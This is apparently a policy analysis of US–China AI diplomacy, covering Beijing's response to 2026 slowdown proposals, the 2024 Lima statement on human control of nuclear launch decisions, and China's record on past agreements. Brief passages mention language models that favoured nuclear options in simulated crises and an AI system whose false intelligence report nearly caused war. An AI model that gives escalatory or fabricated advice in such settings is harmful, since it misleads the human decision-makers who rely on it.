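September 2026 offered a better test of whether Beijing wants American AI to slow down, because three of the most powerful people in the American industry asked for a slowdown. On September 12, Amodei called for slowing frontier development while keeping chip controls on China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him about the pace.

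Beijing responded coldly. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. He didn't comment directly on the proposals to slow down, as Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* (2026) pointed out, so the ministry did not explicitly rule them out.

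State media were blunter. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (2026). According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial objected to banning sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machinery to China, cracking down on distillation, and tightening security at AI companies to prevent theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's development first and negotiate later. That is a hostile description of Amodei's position, but it is close to what McGuire recommends.

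On the same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay about the dangers of AI. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, according to The Korea Times. In the passages The Insider quoted, Chen complained that some countries used national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology, though one might expect a minister with his fears to welcome slower American development.

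This episode weakens the claim that Beijing's aim is to slow America, but doesn't refute it. Amodei's proposal included chip controls, so Beijing was rejecting the whole package. It might react differently to a slowdown with fewer controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty for China by asking, if the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

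A hawk could also reply that Beijing had good reason to hide its pleasure. Trump was already calling the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that would let China get ahead, and Chinese applause would have ruined the campaign. This is possible, but if both Chinese support for a slowdown and Chinese hostility to it are taken as evidence that Beijing wants one, nothing Beijing says could count against the theory.

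### Does Beijing want AI arms control or refuse it?

Hawks disagree about whether China wants arms control on AI. Dodge and Hochberg write that China has "a strong preference" for an international version of it. McGuire writes of China's "longstanding refusal" to agree to substantive arms control with the United States, and he expects it to refuse any limit on its AI capabilities too. All three conclude that Washington should not sign an agreement now.

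McGuire bases part of his case on Chinese military writing. He reports that leading strategists in China's People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He says some of them blame concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union and contributing to its decline. McGuire doesn't name the strategists or quote them at length, so readers can't tell how widely the Chinese military shares these views.

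If he reports them accurately, they fit his own view better than Dodge and Hochberg's. An officer who thinks that arms control helps the stronger side, and that it helped ruin the Soviet Union, would advise a weaker China to avoid it. Someone who sees arms control as a struggle could also try to win it by trapping the opponent in limits, but China would then have to propose some. The published accounts of Geneva and of the three summits in 2026 contain no Chinese proposal for a cap or a pause.

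The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Beijing might like promises that demand little of it and that nobody can check, but refuse anything that required inspectors. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions fits this pattern. It goes beyond nuclear launch, which McGuire predicted in May was probably the only military matter on which the two governments would give up the advantages of AI. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Beijing could accept it without changing anything an outsider could see.

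Overall, the record fits McGuire's view better. Beijing has asked for fewer restrictions on China and a larger say in global rules, and it has agreed to commitments that require little of it. It hasn't asked for limits on frontier AI, even when American companies raised the idea. So there is little reason to fear that China is using the present talks to lure the United States into a slowdown. McGuire's view is also a problem for advocates of an agreement, because they need Beijing to want limits enough to accept inspection.

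### What talks reveal and what they could leak

Some former officials defend the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If Durns is right that Washington lost many of its best sources in China, conversations with Chinese officials are more valuable than they used to be.

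The Geneva talks give a rough idea of how much Americans can expect to learn from such meetings. They learned that Beijing cared more about chips than about frontier risks, and who in the Chinese government handled the subject. They apparently learned little about what Chinese laboratories were building. Meetings between engineers would probably teach them more, but would also give China more information.

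Some Chinese experts also worry that joint testing of models would become a channel for spying on Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs, and any proposal to give outsiders deep access to a model's weights and code would probably cross a red line. Chu herself said that cutting off talks would leave Americans unable to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That remark gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the next meeting.

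Talks take little money or time, but they could leak know-how. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains why technical safety work is hard to share safely. Companies use human ratings of a model's answers to make it behave as they want, and the same method can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model helps with hacking can also be used to make a model better at hacking. Research into how models work internally has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that are short of chips.

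During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. It did not share them with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, China might put AI into more of its weapons if American methods made the AI more reliable.

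RAND therefore suggests sticking mostly to less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, which abilities should cause alarm, and how to report incidents. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. Singer would go further and let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he would not let them share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data from models. He also wants American AI companies to advise the government on what it can safely say.

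The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up is on the safer side of RAND's line. The exchange of testing methods that, according to The Straits Times, Bessent described in November could fall on either side. Explaining that a company tests each model for help with biological weapons, and who sees the results, gives away very little, but handing over the test questions could give away a great deal. There may also be less left to give away than in 2024. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

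## What does the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions show?

The Geneva talks of May 2024 ended without an agreement. Six months later, on November 16, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and both affirmed that human beings should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific promise about AI that both governments have put in writing, and people on each side of the dispute cite it. Its value as evidence depends on how hard it was to reach, how specific it is, what each side gave up, whether anyone can verify compliance, and what it led to.

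### The wording

The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima consists of matching sentences in the two governments' separate accounts of the meeting. The presidents did not sign a document. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The same phrase appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". A few hours later the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed".

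The accounts differ more on military AI in general. In the American readout, the presidents also stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The ministry's main account omits this, but the later overview includes it in almost the same words. Beijing evidently accepted the sentence but did not give it much prominence.

No English version mentions AI in the sentence about nuclear weapons, and only the surrounding sentences show that the presidents had AI in mind. The link is clearer in Chinese, because Han and Yang, reporting from Lima for Xinhua, put the nuclear clause at the end of a long sentence about governing AI. In both languages the presidents spoke of "maintaining" human control. They were claiming that humans already controlled the decision, so neither government promised to change anything.

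### How Beijing came to agree

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

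Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* describes two early setbacks in 2023. In February the United States put forward a declaration on military AI that included the nuclear promise. By November American diplomats had removed it. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins told the United Nations that they did not want it to become "a stumbling block" for other states, which she did not name. That same month the administration hoped to reach an understanding with Xi at Woodside, but it got only a plan for Sullivan to keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official, rather than formal talks.

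Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have been put off because the Americans gave up nothing by making the promise. Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. If Lawfare's explanation is right, Beijing may react the same way in later negotiations, since Americans would naturally begin with proposals that require them to give up little.

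The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. After the Geneva talks that month, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for the next round.

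China had another chance to accept the principle in September, at a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's "Blueprint for Action", in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, which is nearly the wording of the American policy. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), 61 countries endorsed the blueprint and 30, including China, did not.

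An AFP report was headlined *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (Fortune, 2024). That is a little unfair, because the agreement was a non-binding blueprint that covered much else, including AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations. A government could have rejected it without objecting to the nuclear clause. But GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) noted that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

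Two months later Xi accepted the principle. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he replied that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now, and he left the reporters "to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He adds that Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing with Washington, Beijing would openly part ways with Moscow.

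The text China accepted in Lima left out the words "informing and executing", which were in the version it declined in Seoul. Beijing may have been holding out for a narrower promise. It may also have preferred to make the promise to Washington alone, or wanted to settle something with Biden before he left office. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese side, and the ministry's accounts do not explain the change.

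Beijing moved from refusal to agreement without a crisis or any published concession in return, which is good evidence that a Chinese "no" need not be final. But negotiation may be too slow to keep up with AI. If McGuire is right that AI capability doubles every four months, it would double three times during a negotiation of this length, and this one concerned a principle that, as Sullivan remarks, hardly any reasonable person would oppose.

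### The steps before the decision

A decision to launch comes near the end of a long process. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile, software classifies it, and analysts judge the enemy's intent. Planners choose targets and prepare options, and advisers recommend one. Then the leader decides and officers carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision, so a government could hand every earlier step to AI without violating it.

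The 2024 statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader could meet that condition while acting on an AI system's mistake. Suppose that during a tense week over Taiwan, an AI warning system mistakes sunlight reflected off high clouds for the launch of twenty missiles. Another AI system, which summarises intelligence, reports that the enemy has been sending its submarines to sea. A third lists three ways to retaliate and recommends one. The leader, who has ten minutes to decide and cannot check the evidence behind the summary, orders a launch.

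Some arithmetic shows why the intelligence summary matters as much as the alarm. Say the warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. (These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret.) On an ordinary night the chance of an attack might be one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 percent.

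A sensible leader would wait. But if the leader believes, from the intelligence summary, that the chance of an attack that night is one in a thousand, the same alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 91 percent. If the summary is wrong, a leader who reasons correctly can still start a war by mistake.

Some evidence suggests that such errors are possible. War on the Rocks (2026) cites research in which some language models, including one from China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, because an AI system had produced an intelligence report that was false. If that account is right, the danger came from intelligence analysis, which the Lima sentence doesn't cover.

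The American policy of 2022 is better on this point, because "informing" covers warning and analysis and "executing" covers the officers who carry out the order. Even so, it allows AI at every step as long as a human is in the loop, and a tired officer may approve whatever the screen recommends. Time to wait protects a country better. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote that American nuclear forces could survive a first attack, so the country did not depend on launching before enemy missiles landed. In the Taiwan example, a leader who could wait an hour would discover that nothing had landed. An agreement that gave both leaders more time might therefore do more good than one about who makes the launch decision, but it would be far harder to negotiate because it would affect how each country bases its weapons and keeps them on alert.

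### Cost and checking

The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, which had already promised more on its own, and it probably required little of China. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He said the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" on either subject.

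The Lima promise could one day constrain a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wanted a machine that would retaliate without them. If Sullivan is right, the promise also slightly strained Beijing's relations with Moscow. A cap on compute would be a much greater sacrifice, because it would restrict something that both countries are spending enormous sums to obtain.

Neither government's account provides for inspection, and it is hard to see how inspection would work. An inspector inside a command bunker might confirm that a human has the authority to launch, but not how heavily that person relies on a machine's advice, and engineers could change the software the day after the visit. Lawfare had warned after Woodside that low trust and difficult verification would slow any shared position on AI in nuclear command.

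The Lima accounts also show how an argument about compliance would probably go. Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Xi answered that there was no evidence for this and that China was itself a victim of such attacks. He also said that China had always kept its word and that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another". American hawks make the same accusation against Beijing. Without evidence that both sides accept, neither government has any reason to concede such a charge.

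The statement's lack of inspections does little harm, because neither government has much to gain by cheating. A leader will normally want to keep control of launch decisions whatever the rival does. A cap on compute would give each side a reason to cheat, and the gain would be greatest when the other side complied. Even perfect Chinese compliance with the Lima statement would therefore be weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a cap.

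### China's nuclear command since 2024

There is little public evidence on whether AI has a role in Chinese nuclear command. According to CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's October 2024 report on foreign nuclear forces did not mention AI in its pages on China's deterrent. The agency's analysts may have found nothing, or they may have kept their findings secret. CEPA also describes China as uncommunicative about military matters on principle.

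Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that the People's Liberation Army had sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. He was speaking of military decisions in general, and his remarks don't show that the army uses AI to handle nuclear warnings. But they suggest that Chinese commanders want to decide faster, which would give whoever makes the final decision less chance to catch an error.

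Chinese officials recognise the danger, at least on paper. In a 2021 position paper that War on the Rocks quotes, Beijing warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and upset the global strategic balance.

American officials have had little opportunity to ask about Chinese practice. The U.S. Department of Defense complained in 2022 that it had made little progress with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management "despite consistent U.S. efforts". After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump claimed a "very positive response" on denuclearisation. Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). This evidence does not show whether China has changed its nuclear command practice since the 2024 statement.

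### What came of it

Little followed the statement for almost two years. On the day it was made, Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. Reuters, in a report published by ThePrint, called the agreement a first-of-its-kind step but said it was unclear whether more would follow. Nuclear arms talks between American and Chinese officials had already stalled.

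Interest in the principle grew elsewhere. A global commission set up through the REAIM process called for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions to authorise nuclear use under human control, and *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), welcomed the proposal. The United States and China, however, became less willing to endorse non-binding texts on military AI. Both endorsed the outcome document of the first REAIM summit in 2023, and the United States, but not China, endorsed that of the second. In February 2026, RSIS (2026) reported that neither had endorsed that of the third.

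Similar language returned when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. The Chinese government's account of his meeting with Trump included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks interprets as an echo of the 2024 Lima statement. The new wording is much broader because it covers all AI, and much less specific because nobody has defined when an AI system counts as being under control. It does not appear in the three sentences on AI in the White House's fact sheet.

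A meeting followed in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that, under an understanding between Trump and Xi, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff quoted a passage from Xinhua's account in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions.

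Bessent's account is hard to apply. Some warships carry a gun that automatically detects and fires at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. A rule about "any military decisions" would seem to forbid this gun, while a rule about "major military actions" probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who is notified of a decision and may object is involved in it without controlling it.

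The successive promises look like this side by side:

| Promise | What humans must control | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision | The United States; Britain and France made a similar promise | Published policy |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nearly the same | 61 countries, without China | Published text, not binding |
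| Lima, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The United States and China | Matching sentences in separate accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI in general | China | The Chinese account of the summit |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "involved" in "any military decisions" | The United States and China, according to Bessent | A television interview |

Since Lima, the subject has widened from nuclear launch decisions to all military decisions, but the wording has become vaguer and the agreement less well documented. If Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, it could cite only an American official's recollection of it.

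### A class of one or a first step?

McGuire calls the Lima statement "sensible and important", but he doesn't think it is a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. He thinks the nuclear launch decision is "likely a class of one" even among military uses of AI.

He also has a historical explanation for Chinese reluctance. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Nine months later they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China was not part of that crisis or any like it, so he thinks its leaders lack the sense of shared danger that drove those agreements.

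Sullivan described the Lima statement as a first step, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" with basic principles that later work on nuclear risk and AI safety could build on. In April 2025, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories called the statement the most significant advance in US–China AI diplomacy up to then and recommended using it as the starting point for an official dialogue on military uses of AI.

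The Sandia researchers also overstate what the presidents agreed to. They write that Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems", which would include much of the warning and launch machinery. McGuire overstates it slightly too, writing that a human, "not an AI", would always make the decision, although the sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. If careful analysts can read more into one sentence than it contains, two governments could too, each in its own favour.

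The Shenzhen understanding counts against "class of one", at least on paper. But McGuire's claim was about giving up real military advantages, and nobody has shown that either country gave up any. To refute him, China would have to keep AI out of some task that its commanders wanted it to do.

Sullivan partly concedes a related weakness in the case for a first step. He lists several ways in which AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons, including that inspectors can count warheads more easily than algorithms and that one model can have both civilian and military uses. The Lima sentence avoided those problems because it concerned a human decision and set no limit on the technology. A similar next step, such as a shared definition of "major military actions", would avoid them too. The negotiators' experience with the Lima sentence would help with that, but much less with a cap on compute.

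McGuire's theory that agreements need a frightening crisis gets some support from Liao, who told VOA that AI mistakes would keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." Biden and Xi reached the Lima statement without a crisis, which is slight evidence against the theory. But the Lima statement did not require either government to stop doing anything, whereas the 1963 test ban stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

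## How well has China kept other agreements?

Hawks who expect Beijing to break an AI agreement usually cite its past conduct. McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor" but gives no examples. In the Washington Examiner, Durns says Beijing has lied about COVID-19, spy balloons, carbon emissions and its economic statistics. Lying is a reason for distrust, but most of these cases don't involve a broken agreement. Dodge and Hochberg say China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to block their enforcement. For an example, they refer readers to an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment.

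Seven Chinese promises have enough of a public record to test the charge.

### Commercial hacking, 2015

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. No inspectors checked compliance, but private security companies see many attacks because they investigate break-ins for their clients.

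In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. It attributed the 262 break-ins to 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Security executives and government advisers concluded that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word, Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

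But the fall in Chinese hacking had begun more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought it had several causes. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Researchers had publicly exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and in 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers. A week before Xi's visit, Obama said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that FireEye's report did not prove the deal was working.

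The pledge may still have contributed to the fall. The number of break-ins a month fell by about 30 in the fifteen months before July 2015 and by at least 35 in the ten months after it. Lawfare put the count below ten a month from the autumn of 2015, so most of the later fall came within a few months of Xi's visit. The threat of sanctions could also explain that timing, and so could better concealment, since FireEye could only count the break-ins it found.

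Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Some looked for navigation software, which both air forces and manufacturers can use. FireEye said it was difficult to classify such a theft without knowing what the thief did with the data. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's purpose, so Beijing could deny a violation even when investigators had traced the break-in.

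American officials later said that China had resumed hacking in violation of the 2015 agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement's limits. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of China's state security ministry, and said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusation. By then a trade war had removed much of the goodwill behind the pledge. If the American accusations are right, China partly complied for perhaps two years.

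### Extra purchases, 2020 and 2021

In January 2020 China signed the "Phase One" trade deal with the first Trump administration. It promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, or $502.4 billion in all, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). Anyone could check this promise against published trade figures.

In the 2020 Phase One trade deal, China promised to buy about $502 billion of US goods and services over two years. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of that, according to Chad Bown's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), published by the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank. That was less than the roughly $302 billion China would have bought if it had kept buying at its 2017 rate.

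The pandemic and a recession began almost as soon as the deal did. Bown concluded that governments should avoid deals that such events can make impossible to fulfil, and that this one lacked the supporting policies it needed. His explanation makes it hard to prove that China acted in bad faith. But China did benefit from signing. The trade war stopped escalating, although both sides kept most of their tariffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China* (2022).

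China's failure to meet its purchase target under the 2020 Phase One trade deal is the clearest failure in the record, and good monitoring didn't prevent it. The deal is not a close parallel to a limit on AI, though, because it depended on a great many Chinese buyers placing orders during a pandemic. A cap on compute would require a handful of large companies to stay under it, and the government could order them to.

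### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. Until then, the nuclear powers are meant to observe voluntary moratoria on testing, and a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose.

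On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time Washington had directly accused Beijing of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the accusation "completely groundless".

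The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, could check the claim with its worldwide network of sensors. In its first statement, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day and could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, in a fuller statement, the CTBTO (2026) said the sensors had picked up two very small events, twelve seconds apart and far below that level, and that nobody could confidently establish their cause from those data alone.

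The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could not confirm or refute the charge either. It found a signal that could fit an explosion, but said that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found the satellite photographs inconclusive. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, an event that its analysts missed, or no event at all.

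Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German research institute SWP, makes the fullest case for taking the accusation seriously. The State Department estimates the explosion at 10 tonnes. Setting off a blast in a cavity in rock, known as decoupling, can make it appear 20 to 40 times smaller, so the real size would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which is too large for the non-nuclear experiments that the treaty allows. Rombach interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast.

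This argument has two weak points. The multiplication is valid only if China decoupled an explosion, so the larger figure cannot be evidence that it did. Also, the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, but a blast and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. The coordinates may be rough, though, since NORSAR could not fix the position precisely either. Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive.

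Both governments have motives that call for caution. China has conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States, which carried out 1,054, so it would gain more from new data. Trump announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that by August 2026 the State Department's Christopher Yeaw was saying that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing.

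The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so both are partly responsible for the lack of an inspection. Beijing has also made itself harder to trust. Like Russia, it declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe the American test site in Nevada. In a 2020 report, the State Department accused China of blocking data from the monitoring network's sensors, according to The Washington Times (2020).

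Any detection threshold leaves room for some cheating, so the important question is how much a country can gain below it. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that nuclear tests under 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield bombs, and that tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help improve designs. Those gains are useful but would not let China overtake the United States in nuclear weapons.

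### Biological and chemical weapons

China has joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspections. Comparing China's compliance with the two is close to a natural experiment on the effect of inspections.

The State Department's April report on other countries' compliance (2025) has a section on China and the Biological Weapons Convention. It said nobody had ever verified that China dismantled the offensive programme it ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, according to The Washington Times (2025). The 2024 edition cited Chinese research with possible weapons uses, including military work on marine toxins, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Toxin research can also serve medicine or defence, so this work is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove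 that China has made a weapon.

Without inspectors, Washington can do little except ask Beijing about American suspicions. In 2020 Chinese officials did not appear at a video meeting on those suspicions, citing unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) reported that this was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused to discuss them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declared in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive programme. International inspectors have verified its dismantling, and by 2024 they had made more than 500 inspections in China. In 2003 the United States alleged that China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme. The Arms Control Association says such allegations have since diminished, but American officials still raise concerns about Chinese work on drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons. Inspectors who confirm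 that a declared programme has gone cannot prove that no undeclared one exists.

Inspection may not be the only reason for the difference. China's chemical programme was small, so it may have lost little by giving it up, and a country with something to hide might choose to hide it where nobody inspects. Still, two decades of inspections have narrowed the dispute over chemical weapons, while the one over a Cold War germ programme continues.

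### The ozone treaty

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required every country, including China, to stop producing it by 2010.

Emissions should then have kept falling as old foam and refrigerators leaked the gas they still held. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had instead risen after 2012, by about 13,000 tonnes a year, which meant somebody was making the gas again. Foam makers in China told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they were using it.

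In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and the winds that had carried the polluted air there. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

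Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and prosecuted some illegal producers, though they disputed the scale of the problem. Emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea and her colleagues estimated in 2021 that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–17 average and less than before the rise. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in one year.

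Advocates of an AI agreement can take some encouragement from this, because foreign scientists caught a violation from outside China and it largely stopped after they published. But they discovered the rise about five years after it began. At the pace McGuire gives for AI, capability would double fifteen times in that period.

The culprits also seem to have been small companies trying to save money, not the Chinese state, so Beijing had little to lose by closing them down. A secret AI project big enough to matter would probably have official backing, so publicity alone would be less likely to stop it.

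China's promises not to help other countries build nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them show the same gap between what the state does and what companies do. A Congressional Research Service report of May 2026 found that the government had stopped its direct involvement in nuclear-related proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems. But Chinese companies still sell related goods to Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2026). Washington has repeatedly complained that China's export controls are weak. Foreigners often can't tell whether Beijing is unable to stop such sales or unwilling to. Beijing could less believably blame weak control for violations involving frontier AI, because only a few companies have enough chips to develop it.

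### What separates the kept promises from the broken ones?

| Promise | How precise? | Who could check? | Price of breaking it | Beijing's interest in keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking (2015) | Vague about purpose | Security companies, on victims' networks | Threatened sanctions | Weak, since stolen designs are valuable | Break-ins fell, then the US charged a breach |
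| Extra purchases (2020) | Exact, in dollars | Anyone, from trade figures | Little beyond existing tariffs | Mixed | Missed by over $213 billion |
| No nuclear tests | Exact | A global network, above about 500 tonnes | A possible return to American testing | Weak, since China has little test data | Disputed |
| No biological weapons | Vague about research | No inspectors | American criticism | Unclear | Suspected, never settled |
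| No chemical weapons | Fairly exact | International inspectors | Censure and possible sanctions | Probably strong, since the old programme was small | Declared programme dismantled |
| No CFC-11 production | Exact | Air-monitoring stations abroad | Bad publicity and possible trade measures | Fairly strong, since substitutes existed | Broken by companies, then mostly restored |
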